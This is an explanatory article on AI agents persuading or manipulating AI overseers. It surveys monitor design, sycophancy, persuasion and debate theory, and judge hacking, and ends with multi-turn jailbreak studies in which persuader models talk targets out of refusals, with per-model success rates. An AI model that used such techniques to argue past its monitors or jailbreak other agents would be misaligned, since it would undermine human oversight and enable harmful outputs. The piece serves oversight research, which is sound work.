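# AI systems persuading or manipulating AI monitors, judges and fellow agents in extended dialogue

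## AI overseers that can be talked to

Developers now build most AI agents on large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These agents can write software, search the web or run commands on a computer for hours with little human attention. Companies increasingly use other language models to keep agents in check and grade their output. A model that checks, grades or approves another model's work is called an *overseer*. Because an overseer reads and writes ordinary language, the model it oversees may be able to argue with it. This raises the question of whether a capable model could, over several *turns* of conversation (a turn is one message and the reply to it), talk an overseer or a fellow agent into abandoning its verdict or its rules.

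Overseers come in two main kinds. A *monitor* watches another model's behaviour and flags or stops whatever breaks a policy. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one such monitor, a second model that checks each risky step by the company's programming agent, such as a shell command or a web request, before it runs. If a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches" and the agent tries to delete the shared copies on a server, the monitor blocks the deletion, since the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

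A *judge* gives a verdict or score on an answer, a text or a dispute. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score each CV against the job's requirements. AI companies use judges on a far larger scale. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, lists uses that include scoring benchmark answers, classifying content in live products and replacing human raters during model training.

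The third role is the *collaborating agent*, which shares a task with another model and acts on what that model tells it. For example, Claude Code's main agent can hand part of a job to a subagent, which does the work and reports back. Neither has to approve the other's work, but each can mislead the other. This role can overlap with oversight. OpenAI runs an AI code reviewer on every change its engineers propose, and a reviewer of that sort both helps with the work and checks it.

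### Why developers use models for this work

AI overseers are used largely because there are so many actions to review. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI oversees its coding agent, Codex. The agent works freely inside a sandbox, a walled-off part of the computer, and must ask before it does anything outside. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 720 reached that boundary, and each would previously have interrupted a person. A reviewer model approved 713 of them and denied 7, of which only 3 ended with a question to the user.

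People are also poor at this job when they have to do it all day. Anthropic's users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, while *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports 97%. The company hired 1,053 testers and inserted one plainly dangerous command into each session. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands and the monitor caught 89%. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. The gap may overstate the monitor's advantage, because the testers worked in a mock environment with nothing of their own at stake and Anthropic was testing its own product. Anthropic still considered the gap wide enough to make the monitor the default on most of its paid plans.

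Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Wardens* that human evaluators struggle with the complexity of model outputs as well as their quantity, especially when the model is more capable than the evaluator. *Scalable oversight* methods aim to let a weaker supervisor reliably judge a stronger system's work. Some of them, such as *debate*, in which two models argue for opposing answers before a judge, depend on the judge being open to argument.

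### Why an overseer can be argued with

A file permission grants or denies access regardless of what the requester says, whereas the text a language model reads can change its decision. David C explains why by comparing LLMs with databases. Attackers used to put commands into database fields meant for names and addresses, and engineers solved the problem by making the database engine keep instructions and data strictly apart. An LLM has no such separation. It receives both as one run of text and predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all of it. If a job candidate hides an instruction to approve the application in a CV, an LLM judging it may therefore obey. Security specialists call this *prompt injection*, and David C doubts that anyone will ever fully fix it.

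Persuasion is subtler than injection because it offers reasons rather than orders, but both reach the overseer through the text it reads. Persuasion may be harder to block, since a developer can tell a judge to ignore commands in a CV but can hardly tell it to ignore the contents, which it has to weigh. Overseers also have to decide what people's words authorise, and they can get this wrong even when nobody is trying to mislead them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor had noticed the danger but took something the user had said as consent to it.

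How a model treats a message also depends on who seems to have sent it. Chat models learn to treat one part of their input as coming from the user, but another model's message can appear there. Anthropic notes that a subagent receives the main agent's instruction where the user's message would normally be, "so tasks look fully authorized".

That position matters because of *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with whoever is talking to it, even when that makes its answers less accurate. Its cause is disputed. Developers typically train a chat model in three stages: pre-training on large amounts of text, instruction tuning on sample requests with good replies, and preference training, in which the model learns to produce the kind of reply that raters preferred. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) emphasises the last stage, whose best-known form is reinforcement learning from human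 feedback (RLHF). If raters favour replies that accept a question's premise, the reward learned from their choices will favour agreement in general, and training on that reward makes the model more sycophantic.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, checked this using three open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. They tested every copy for three kinds of sycophancy: dropping correct answers under pushback, echoing the user's opinions, and flattering people who asked for advice. In all nine comparisons, the model had reached at least 92% of its later score before preference training began. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine, by 4.2 percentage points on average. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports mixed evidence. Raters preferred slightly more validating replies on average, but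 ties were common, and the biggest margins often appeared where agreement was the right response.

The pushback test is the closest to an overseer's position. The raw pre-trained models did worst on it, abandoning correct answers 59% to 78% of the time, and all three models gave way somewhat less often by the end of training. So training models to be agreeable explains at most part of the problem, and some of it seems to come from learning to continue text in the first place. These models were small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the result may not apply to the large models that companies use as overseers. If it does, developers cannot make a judge resist pushback just by redoing the last stage of training.

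Unlike a single message, a conversation gives a model its own earlier replies to predict from, including any partial concessions. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) represents a model's answer *y* to a question *x* as a draw from the probability distribution *p*(*y* | *x*, ∅) when nothing came before, and from *p*(*y* | *x*, *c*) after a conversation *c*, which includes everything said so far. The model itself doesn't change, and a fresh conversation would restore the first distribution. When Geng and colleagues had one model try to influence another for ten rounds, the second model's answers and actions both shifted.

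### Persuasion, manipulation and flips

A judge can rightly change its verdict after hearing a good argument, so any account of the danger must separate good influence from bad. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), written mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, is the usual starting point. The paper defines *persuasion* as influence on a belief or action that the other party could, at least in theory, resist. *Rational persuasion* works through relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. *Manipulation* exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage the target's decision-making. It classes deception, the planting of a false belief, as one form of manipulation.

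El-Sayed and colleagues wrote their definitions with human targets in mind. Wachowiak and colleagues apply them to AI agents, which a *persuader* model tries to influence, for instance to hire the weaker candidate or open up private files. Most of the scheme still applies. A persuader can certainly misinform an LLM and exploit a bias towards agreement, though whether an LLM has any "cognitive autonomy" to damage is a philosophical question. Two of the features that El-Sayed and colleagues consider new in AI persuasion also apply to AI targets. The persuader can adjust to each reply, and a long exchange lets it move the target in steps too small to notice.

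They admit that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice. In one of their examples, a fitness coach cites good evidence for exercise and shames the client's body in the same session. Honest reasoning doesn't guarantee a good result either, since someone may be persuaded to cook a child a nutritious meal without knowing that the child is allergic to it. An overseer is often in a similar position, because the model it checks tends to know more about the work than it does.

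Experimenters therefore mostly classify the outcome rather than the argument. A *flip* is a change from the target's first verdict or answer after pressure. *Jagged Judges* calls a flip *corrective* if it moves towards the correct answer and *corrupting* if it moves away. Sycophancy researchers call these progressive and regressive. A flip is easy to see on a yes-or-no question, but on a five-point scale the Meta team counted only changes of two points or more. It also measured how often verdicts changed when it repeated the question without pressure, because only changes beyond that baseline rate can be attributed to pressure.

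A flip rate alone can be badly misleading. A judge that never changes its answer has perfect *resistance*, meaning it keeps a right answer under wrong pressure, but no *receptivity*, the ability to give up a wrong answer when shown the right one. Telling the two apart requires a known correct answer, which many questions put to judges lack, so the Meta team had to leave its political items out of that part of the count.

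The pressure can be *scripted* or *adaptive*. With scripted pressure, the experimenter fixes the challenges in advance, which makes it easy to compare targets. With adaptive pressure, a persuader model writes each challenge based on the conversation so far. Adaptive pressure is much closer to what a capable model under oversight could do, but the result depends on how good the persuader is.

### From human gatekeepers to AI ones

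This worry is older than language models. In the early 2000s, some people proposed keeping a superhuman AI in sealed hardware, where it could communicate only by text with its programmers. Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, answered that such an AI would talk its keepers into releasing it, and offered to play the AI himself. Nathan Russell played the gatekeeper in March 2002, and David McFadzean did in July. Each had to keep talking for at least two hours and would receive money for keeping the AI in its box, $10 for Russell and $20 for McFadzean. Both let it out. The players had agreed to publish only the outcome, so what they said is not publicly known.

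The role-plays are thin evidence, and Yudkowsky calls them "strictly anecdotal". A human played the AI, and the gatekeepers had volunteered because they were sure of themselves. Yudkowsky later played three games for higher stakes, winning one and losing two. The role-plays still shaped how people thought about containment. *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016) reported that others had repeated the result, and concluded that an untrusted system above some level of intelligence should not hold two-way conversations. The four preregistered experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) provide stronger evidence about AI persuading people, although their participants were not asked to keep an AI contained.

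An AI gatekeeper might seem the obvious replacement for a human one because it does not get bored or need money. *I Want to Break Free!* (Campedelli, Penzo and colleagues, 2024) was an early test using role-play between the modest open models of the day. One model played a prison guard, and another played a prisoner who wanted either an extra hour in the yard or to escape. The guards granted yard time fairly often but very rarely agreed to an escape. Codex's reviewer makes real decisions about whether an agent may act outside its sandbox, and Trębacz and colleagues say they watch for attempts to game it.

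### What the evidence has to establish

It is tempting to go straight from "models can be argued with" to "a capable model could argue its way past the systems meant to contain it". That inference needs three claims, and strong support for one of them does nothing for the others:

1. Models can talk other models out of refusals.
2. Overseers share the weakness.
3. The weakness matters in the way overseers are really used.

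A chatbot that refuses a request is turning down the user it is meant to help, so its helpfulness works against its rules. A monitor has no duty to help the agent it watches. Trębacz and colleagues give this as a reason for using a separate reviewer, since the working agent is under pressure to treat a boundary as one more obstacle, while the reviewer only has to decide whether the action should run. However, companies build overseers from the same general-purpose models they sell as assistants (Codex's reviewer runs on GPT-5.4, and Claude Code's monitor ran on Sonnet 4.6 at launch), so the overseers inherit any sycophancy those models have. Only tests of models working as overseers can show which of these factors matters more.

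The claim about real use is the easiest to skip. A model that scores a CV and moves on to the next gets no reply, so how well it would withstand ten turns of argument doesn't matter. Anthropic goes further and removes the agent's own prose from what the monitor reads, so that the agent "can't talk the classifier into making a bad call". Some back-and-forth remains, because a blocked agent receives the reason for the denial and may try something else. A human takes over only after three denials in a row or twenty in a session. Collaborating agents are more exposed because they work by reading each other's messages, so a developer can't remove those messages without ending the collaboration.

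## What theory predicts when a judge faces a skilled persuader

Since the 1980s, economists have studied how someone who knows less than a persuader should weigh what the persuader says, though their examples are buyers and courtroom judges rather than AI overseers. Computer scientists have been developing a theory of debate around the same problem since 2018. Both groups can identify which features of the judge, the evidence and the persuader determine whether the judge reaches the truth, but neither can predict how a particular model will behave.

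### What a judge can read into silence

Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) considers a seller who knows the quality of a product and a buyer who does not. The seller may stay silent but cannot lie, because the buyer can check any claim. Economists call this a *persuasion game*. Suppose quality is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 10. A buyer who hears nothing might guess the average, 5.5. Sellers with a quality of 6 or more would then do better to reveal it, which leaves only qualities 1 to 5 among the silent, with an average of 3. Sellers with a quality of 4 or 5 now gain by revealing it too, which lowers the average to 2, so sellers with a quality of 3 also reveal it. This continues until only a seller with a quality of 1 has no reason to speak. A buyer who understands this assumes that a silent seller has the lowest quality, so sellers cannot hide their quality by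 staying silent.

The same reasoning applies to an overseer. If a programming agent could have shown the results of a test suite and didn't, a sceptical judge should assume that the tests failed. This inference holds only if the judge knows that the results exist, that the agent has them and that sharing them would be no burden. Those conditions often fail in *consultancy*, a set-up in which one model argues for a single assigned answer to a judge. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) point out in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* that when a consultant shows no contrary evidence, the judge cannot tell whether none exists or the consultant is hiding it. The inference also requires evidence that the judge can check, such as a test log it can reproduce, rather than an agent's assurance that its change is safe.

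*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) considers a less suspicious judge, who takes the evidence at face value and draws no conclusion from what is missing. A single interested party can lead such a judge to almost any conclusion by showing only the favourable facts. Competition between parties can prevent this, provided that for every wrong decision some party prefers the right one and can prove the facts that support it. The judge then doesn't need to work out anyone's motives, because a rival will supply whatever the first party left out. This is the best economic argument for letting an AI judge hear two sides, but it requires that the two sides really want different outcomes and that the judge can recognise a decisive fact.

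### A rational judge can still be steered

A persuader who decides what evidence is produced can sway even a perfectly rational judge who can check that evidence. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows this with the example of a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge starts with a 0.3 probability that the defendant is guilty and convicts if that probability reaches 0.5. The prosecutor chooses the investigation, which the judge knows all about, and must report the result truthfully.

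An investigation that always found the truth would convict 30 defendants in 100, and no investigation would convict none. The prosecutor's best choice lies between them. It always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, and also does so for three in every seven innocent defendants:

| Out of 100 defendants | Guilty | Innocent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence points to guilt | 30 | 30 | 60 |
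| Evidence clears the defendant | 0 | 40 | 40 |

When the evidence points to guilt, Bayes' rule puts the probability of guilt at 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5. That is just enough to convict, so the judge convicts 60 defendants in 100 while knowing that only 30 are guilty.

The prosecutor cannot do better than this. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) explains that a rational judge's beliefs after the evidence must average out to the belief held before it. Here the average is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. If the judge convicts with probability *p*, and only when their belief in guilt is at least 0.5, then 0.5*p* cannot exceed 0.3, so *p* cannot exceed 0.6. The judge gains nothing from the investigation, because acquitting everybody would have been right 70 times in 100, and following the evidence is also right 70 times, with 30 correct convictions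 and 40 correct acquittals.

An agent that chooses which tests to run on its own code has some of the prosecutor's power, even if it reports every result honestly. Its overseer can know this and still approve bad work, because each approval is reasonable given the evidence the overseer has. The remedy is for the overseer, or somebody neutral, to choose the tests.

The limit of 0.6 holds only if the judge is rational. The limit is the judge's starting belief in guilt divided by the threshold for conviction, so if flattery or repetition lowers the threshold from 0.5 to 0.4, the prosecutor can win 75% of the time, and at 0.3 the prosecutor can win every time. If the judge forgets who designed the investigation and trusts any incriminating result, the prosecutor can choose an investigation that incriminates everyone. A judge who ignores all evidence and acquits everybody does no worse against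 this prosecutor than the rational judge, since both are right 70 times in 100. Ignoring the evidence would do harm only if the investigator were honest, because all 30 guilty defendants would then go free when the evidence could have convicted them. How easily a judge should be persuaded therefore depends on who is likely to be talking to it.

A persuader can also gain by choosing when to disclose information. Cheng and You describe a model by Ely (2017) in which a situation starts out fine and turns bad at an unpredictable moment. The other party lets things continue as long as the probability it assigns to their having turned bad is at most *p*\*. A persuader who wants things to continue does best to disclose nothing until that probability reaches *p*\*. From then on, it reveals bad news only some of the time, just often enough that hearing nothing keeps the probability from rising above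 *p*\*. Every message is true, and the persuader influences the other party only by delaying bad news. A monitor that relies on an agent's own progress reports could face the same policy.

### Debate as a way to strengthen a weak judge

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI agents through competition. Two agents take turns making short statements about a question, up to a limit, and a human then decides which gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and the agents learn by playing against copies of themselves. The proposal depends on the claim that, in this game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others.

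The theoretical support for debate comes from complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. A judge limited to polynomial time (time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size) can settle problems in the class NP by checking a short written proof. With two debaters who play perfectly, the same judge can settle everything in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

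Debate can let a judge decide a question whose full proof would be too long to check, and a board game shows how. A written proof that White can force a win would have to answer every possible reply by Black, every reply to the next move, and so on, and could become astronomically long. In a debate, one side plays White and the other plays Black. If both play perfectly, a single game shows whether White can force a win, and the judge only has to look at the final position. Similarly, a debater who thinks an argument is wrong picks its weakest step, the opponent defends that step with smaller steps, and the two continue until they reach something the judge can check directly.

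Perfect play is a strong assumption, and Irving and colleagues acknowledged that the analogy leaves out many important considerations. In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) proposed judging a debate design more directly, by how accurate the most persuasive answer under it is. Even in their deliberately simple models of debate, debaters had a reason to confuse the judge, or to stall to avoid losing.

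### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano raised a deeper objection in *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (2020), after OpenAI had tried debates with human participants. According to *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, dishonest debaters in those studies could win in two ways. They could use ambiguous language, which Barnes and Christiano proposed to counter with a form of cross-examination, or they could make an *obfuscated argument*, a long argument with a flaw that is very hard to find.

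A dishonest debater could claim that a 600-digit number is prime when it is not. It divides the possible factors into a million ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. A quick calculation can show that the number has a factor without revealing the factor, so the honest debater knows that at least one of the million claims is false. But to say which one, it would have to factor the number, which it cannot do. If it picks a range at random, it will almost certainly pick one where the claim is true and lose.

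The dishonest debater doesn't know where the flaw is either, so the problem isn't that one side is cleverer. The judge can't just accept the honest debater's complaint that there must be a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest debater could make the same complaint about a sound argument. In this example the judge could run the quick calculation itself, but most hard questions have no such shortcut.

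Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, answered part of the objection. The 2018 theory let the honest debater carry out an exponential number of steps, a number that can double each time the problem grows by one unit. In the new protocols, the honest debater needs only polynomially many steps, even against a liar that uses exponentially many. Roughly, one debater writes out a computation, the other points to a step that went wrong, and the judge checks that step. The honest debater must be able to follow the whole computation itself, which restricts the protocols to a narrower class of problems.

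*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes a protocol in which one debater, the *prover*, breaks its claim into sub-claims. The other, the *estimator*, gives each sub-claim a probability of being true instead of having to find the flaw. The prover must then pick one of these estimates and argue that it is too high or too low. In the factoring example, the estimator could give every range the same tiny chance of containing the factor. The prover couldn't show that any of these estimates is wrong, because it doesn't know where the factor is.

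The drawback is that honest arguments must be *stable*, meaning that small errors about the sub-claims do not change the conclusion. An honest proof with a million essential steps is not stable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues obtain stability by resting each claim on a majority vote among independent pieces of evidence, but the debate itself cannot verify that the evidence is independent. Ten papers might all reuse one faulty dataset, for example. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, a forum post, tries to formalise this problem, though its author notes that nobody who works on debate protocols has checked it.

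*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) builds the stability requirement into the rules. Its example is a research agent that defends a statistical assumption by saying that most published papers on the subject support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and the agent asserts that 66 of them support the assumption. If most papers do not, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of the 66 assertions are false. A challenger that picks one of the 66 at random has about a one in four chance of finding a false one. If the agent had claimed only 50 supporting papers, a single false assertion would overturn the majority, and the challenger might have to check all 50 to find it. The rules therefore let the challenger win outright by showing that the argument is this fragile.

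Li and colleagues measure fragility with a number, *ρ*, which is 4 in the first case. The challenger's chance of catching a lie is at least 1/*ρ* at one level of argument and at least 1/*ρ*<sup>*d*</sup> after *d* levels. If each claim splits into 99 sub-claims over three levels, an exhaustive check would cover 970,299 claims at the bottom. With *ρ* = 4, a single debate has at least a 1/64 chance of catching the lie, so about 290 repetitions would catch it with 99% probability.

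The new rules also give a stronger guarantee than prover-estimator debate, because they make honesty the best strategy on every question, whatever the opponent does. Prover-estimator debate ensures that each dishonest strategy has some winning reply, but that reply may depend on the strategy in a complicated way, and the protocol protects against errors only on average across questions. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better on these problems if it treats the judge as a black box that returns answers.

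### When the judge itself is wrong

The theory's weakest point is that it treats the judge as a black box whose decisions about simple enough claims count as correct. The theorems show that debate can extend the judge's opinions, including mistaken ones, to harder questions. Random mistakes do limited damage because repeating the question averages them out, but systematic mistakes are more serious because a debater can learn them. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues call the exploitation of a judge's biases *judge hacking*. They credit Voudouris, Witte and Akata's *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026) with showing that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win.

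Recursion makes the problem worse, because the debaters choose which claim the judge finally sees. Suppose a judge gets only 1% of simple claims wrong, an excellent result on a random sample. If an honest debater splits a true claim into 99 sub-claims and the judge's errors are independent, the chance that the judge would get at least one wrong is 1 − 0.99<sup>99</sup>, or about 63%. A dishonest challenger that knows the judge's weaknesses can take the debate to that sub-claim and win. A dishonest defender can choose a breakdown in which the judge would miss every false sub-claim. A judge's average error rate is therefore a poor guide to how it will do on the claims debaters choose. By Carro and colleagues' account, Voudouris and colleagues argue that what matters is a judge's reliability on the worst claim a debater could steer it to.

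Their suggested repair is a *jury*, which pools the verdicts of several judges. The classic argument for juries goes back to Condorcet in the eighteenth century. If each judge is right 70% of the time and they err independently, a majority of three is right 78% of the time and a majority of seven 87%. Everything depends on the independence. *SLMJury* (2026) gives a formula for the variance of a jury's combined error:

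(1/*K*) × *ε*(1 − *ε*) × [1 + (*K* − 1)*r*]

If judges' errors are uncorrelated, a panel of seven has one-seventh the error variance of a single judge. With an average correlation of 0.5 between two judges' errors, the panel's variance is four-sevenths of a single judge's, and adding more judges can't bring it below half. If the errors are identical, extra judges add cost without reducing the variance. Voudouris and colleagues likewise predict that when judges share a bias, enlarging the panel won't correct the majority's mistake.

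Judges whose errors are only weakly correlated on ordinary questions may still fail together against a deliberate persuader. A three-judge jury that decides by majority vote gets a claim wrong exactly when at least two judges misjudge it, so a persuader who can choose the claim needs only one blind spot that two judges share, however rare. The judges must therefore differ in the errors a persuader can exploit. Using models from different companies does not ensure this, since they may have learned from much the same text. Long conversations make it harder still, because a persuader can include one argument aimed at the first judge's weakness and another aimed at the second's, and win both votes with the same transcript.

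How a jury combines its scores also matters. *RoPoLL*, a theoretical study of juries of language models, treats a sycophantic judge as a faulty component that may return any score. If the jury takes a plain average, one such judge can shift the result by any amount, at least when the scale is unbounded. Robust averaging, which limits the influence of extreme scores, tolerates faults in up to half the jury, but it doesn't protect against a weakness that most members share, because the faulty scores are then no longer the extreme ones.

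### What only experiments can settle

The theory doesn't specify how large the errors of real AI judges are or how well a persuader can predict them. Predictability may well matter more. Unpredictable errors, even frequent ones, are hard for a persuader to exploit, and repeated questions or extra judges can correct them. But a judge with one consistent weakness can score well on every benchmark and still be misled by any persuader that has found it. Extended dialogue makes the weakness easier to find, because each of the judge's replies shows what did and didn't sway it.

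There is already reason to doubt that judges can recognise a flaw once someone has pointed it out, which is the theory's minimum standard. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, read 12 logic debates that their best judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, had decided wrongly. In 11, the judge had made a logical error itself, often even though the honest debater had correctly identified the flaw. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, argues that when a model grades an answer it has just read, with no reference answer for comparison, its verdict fails to track correctness for structural reasons. Human judges have predictable weaknesses too. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, found that rhetorical devices such as jargon and padding together moved people's verdicts 8.6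 percentage points towards whichever side used them, whether or not that side was right.

It may be most useful to measure whether a judge checks what it hears. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found that a critic helped only if it was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge treated the critic's statements as claims to verify. In the pairings where debate did not help, judges checked much less on their own once a critic joined.

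## Experiments in which one model presses another to drop a refusal

Developers train chat models to refuse some requests, such as those for instructions to build a weapon. *Jailbreaking* means getting a model to comply anyway. It used to take a skilled person or a lot of computation, but researchers can now have a second language model do it by talking to the first. Their experiments leave little doubt that models can talk other models out of refusals. It is much less clear how often this happens, because the published success rates measure very different things.

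### What a 97% success rate counts

In *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026) used four *reasoning models*, which work through a problem in text before they answer, as persuaders. They prepared 70 harmful requests in seven categories, including cybercrime, poison and weapons. In each conversation, the persuader's private instructions contained one request and guidance on how to run the conversation, and it then talked to a target for ten turns. The nine targets included GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. They were instructed only to be a helpful assistant and could see the whole conversation. Every persuader faced every target on every request, for a total of 2,520 conversations and 25,200 replies.

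GPT-4.1, Grok 3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash graded each reply from 0 to 5. Grok 3 was also a target, and Gemini 2.5 Flash was both a target and a persuader. Only a 5, which meant detailed guidance that a layperson could follow, counted as a jailbreak. The headline success rate was 97.14%.

The headline figure counts a request as a success if it earned a 5 in at least one of the 36 pairings of persuader and target, which 68 of the 70 requests did. A request that succeeded in one pairing counts the same as a request that succeeded in all 36, so a modest success rate per conversation could produce the same figure. If each conversation had an independent 10% chance of success, for example, the chance of at least one success in 36 would be 1 − 0.9<sup>36</sup>, or about 98%.

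The figures for individual models are more informative, although they also pool results. A persuader's figure is the share of requests on which it got at least one of nine targets to drop its refusal, and a target's figure is the share on which it gave in to at least one of four persuaders.

| Role | Model | Share of the 70 requests with at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| Persuader | DeepSeek-R1 | 90% |
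| Persuader | Grok 3 Mini | 87.14% |
| Persuader | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.43% |
| Persuader | Qwen3 235B | 12.86% |
| Target | DeepSeek-V3 | 90% |
| Target | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.43% |
| Target | Qwen3 30B | 71.43% |
| Target | GPT-4o | 61.43% |
| Target | o4-mini | 34.29% |
| Target | Llama 3.1 70B | 32.86% |
| Target | Claude 4 Sonnet | 2.86% |

Even with four persuaders, Claude 4 Sonnet gave a top-scoring answer to only two of the 70 requests. Qwen3 235B failed as a persuader largely because it repeatedly revealed its aim, and it sometimes confused which side it was on.

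To test whether the conversations caused the targets to comply, the team also put each request to them directly. DeepSeek-V3 complied most often, scoring a 5 on 4.28% of direct requests (3 of 70), compared with 90% under persuasion. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the persuaders' advantage, because a direct request appears to have had one chance to succeed, whereas four persuaders with ten turns each had 40 chances against the same target.

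A second control addresses part of that problem. The team gave the persuader's instructions to DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, and had it talk to all nine targets about a random subset of the requests. Only 4 of the 900 replies (0.4%) scored 5, compared with a range from 2.3% of replies on drugs to 7.9% on cybercrime in the main experiment. Ten turns of conversation with just any model are therefore not enough to reproduce the main result. Hagendorff and colleagues conclude that reasoning ability is essential, but a single non-reasoning persuader is weak evidence for that, especially as Qwen3 235B could reason and still mostly failed.

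### A model against its own copy

The targets in that study are old by now. Nogueira, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Persuasion Enables Guardrail Override in Frontier LLMs*, tested three newer models, Claude Opus 4.7, Qwen3.5-397B and Grok 4.20, in all nine pairings, so that each model also faced a copy of itself. The persuader had five turns to get a persuasive essay for a claim that contradicts settled science or history. There were six such claims: that evolution is false, that the earth is flat, that humans are not changing the climate, that vaccines are unsafe, that racial groups differ in innate intelligence, and that the Holocaust did not happen. Ten runs of each combination made 540 conversations, and the targets wrote the essay in 155 of them. The average rates, across the six topics, were:

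| Persuader | Target: Grok 4.20 | Target: Qwen3.5-397B | Target: Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 0% | 5% | 30% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 15% | 28% | 58% |
| Opus 4.7 | 17% | 40% | 65% |

Opus's success rate against its copy was 65% overall but varied widely by topic. The target wrote the essay in all 30 conversations on evolution, the flat earth and climate change, in five of ten on vaccines, in four of ten on race and in none on the Holocaust.

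The table gives little support to the idea that models are best at persuading copies of themselves. Opus was both the most effective persuader and the most compliant target, so its high success rate against itself would be expected anyway. Grok never persuaded its own copy to write an essay. In *PsychoPass* (2026), a set of 7,525 automated conversations with four open models, Llama 3.1 8B succeeded against itself 69% of the time, within the range of its rates against the other three targets (48% to 81%).

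Opus wrote the requested essay in its first reply in 17% of conversations, before the persuader had pushed back on anything, and had written it by the fifth turn in 51%. Pressure after the first message can therefore account for at most 34 of those 51 percentage points. Nogueira and colleagues state that these models refuse when asked directly, but they report no direct-request control of the kind Hagendorff and colleagues ran. Targets that give way seem to do so early. Over all 540 conversations, the cumulative compliance rate was 6% after one turn, 22% after two, 26% after three and about 28% after five. Hagendorff and colleagues also found that conversations longer than ten turns brought no more success.

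### When the persuader refuses

Only one of the 90 conversations about Holocaust denial produced an essay, which looks like a very firm refusal by the targets. Part of it was a refusal by the persuaders. Nogueira and colleagues had a model check whether each persuader's opening message actually asked for the essay. Qwen3.5-397B did not ask in any of the 29 Holocaust conversations that the checker classified, and it asked in only 13 of 30 on race. Its zeros on those topics therefore say little about the targets. (The single Holocaust essay came, oddly, from one of Qwen's conversations with Grok.)

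Grok always asked the target to write Holocaust denial, and Opus asked in 83% of its conversations on the topic. The paper's main table shows no successes in their 60 combined conversations, although its text gives a slightly different count. So the targets resisted five turns of argument from a leading model. Their resistance came from training. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from an older generation, wrote Holocaust denial for Opus in seven of ten runs, and every persuader tried against it had an average success rate of at least 78% across the six topics.

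Nogueira and colleagues also varied the persuader while keeping Qwen3.5-397B as the target. The older Qwen2.5-7B averaged 10%. Three Qwen3.5 models, the largest about a hundred times the size of the smallest, averaged 27%, 27% and 28%, and Opus averaged 40%. The persuader's family and generation made a difference, but its size within one family made almost none. Opus's figure may be too low because an output limit cut off many of its messages mid-sentence.

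### How newer models hold up

*Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2025) found that test conversations experimenters had written in advance produced almost no failures in newer models within a year of the test's release. Methods that adapted to the target's replies succeeded in 45%, 19% and 77% of cases on three tasks. A model's good record against scripted pressure is therefore weak evidence of how it will do against a persuader that responds to it.

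Recent results on how well models resist adaptive pressure vary widely. *SEMA-Auto* (2026) found that GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Astra and the open model gpt-oss-120b all robustly resisted every multi-turn attacker that had no special training. In *PsychoPass*, however, an ordinary 8-billion-parameter persuader got gpt-oss-120b to give way in 48% of its conversations. Both findings may be correct, since the studies differ in their requests, their graders and probably much else, but nobody could have predicted one from the other.

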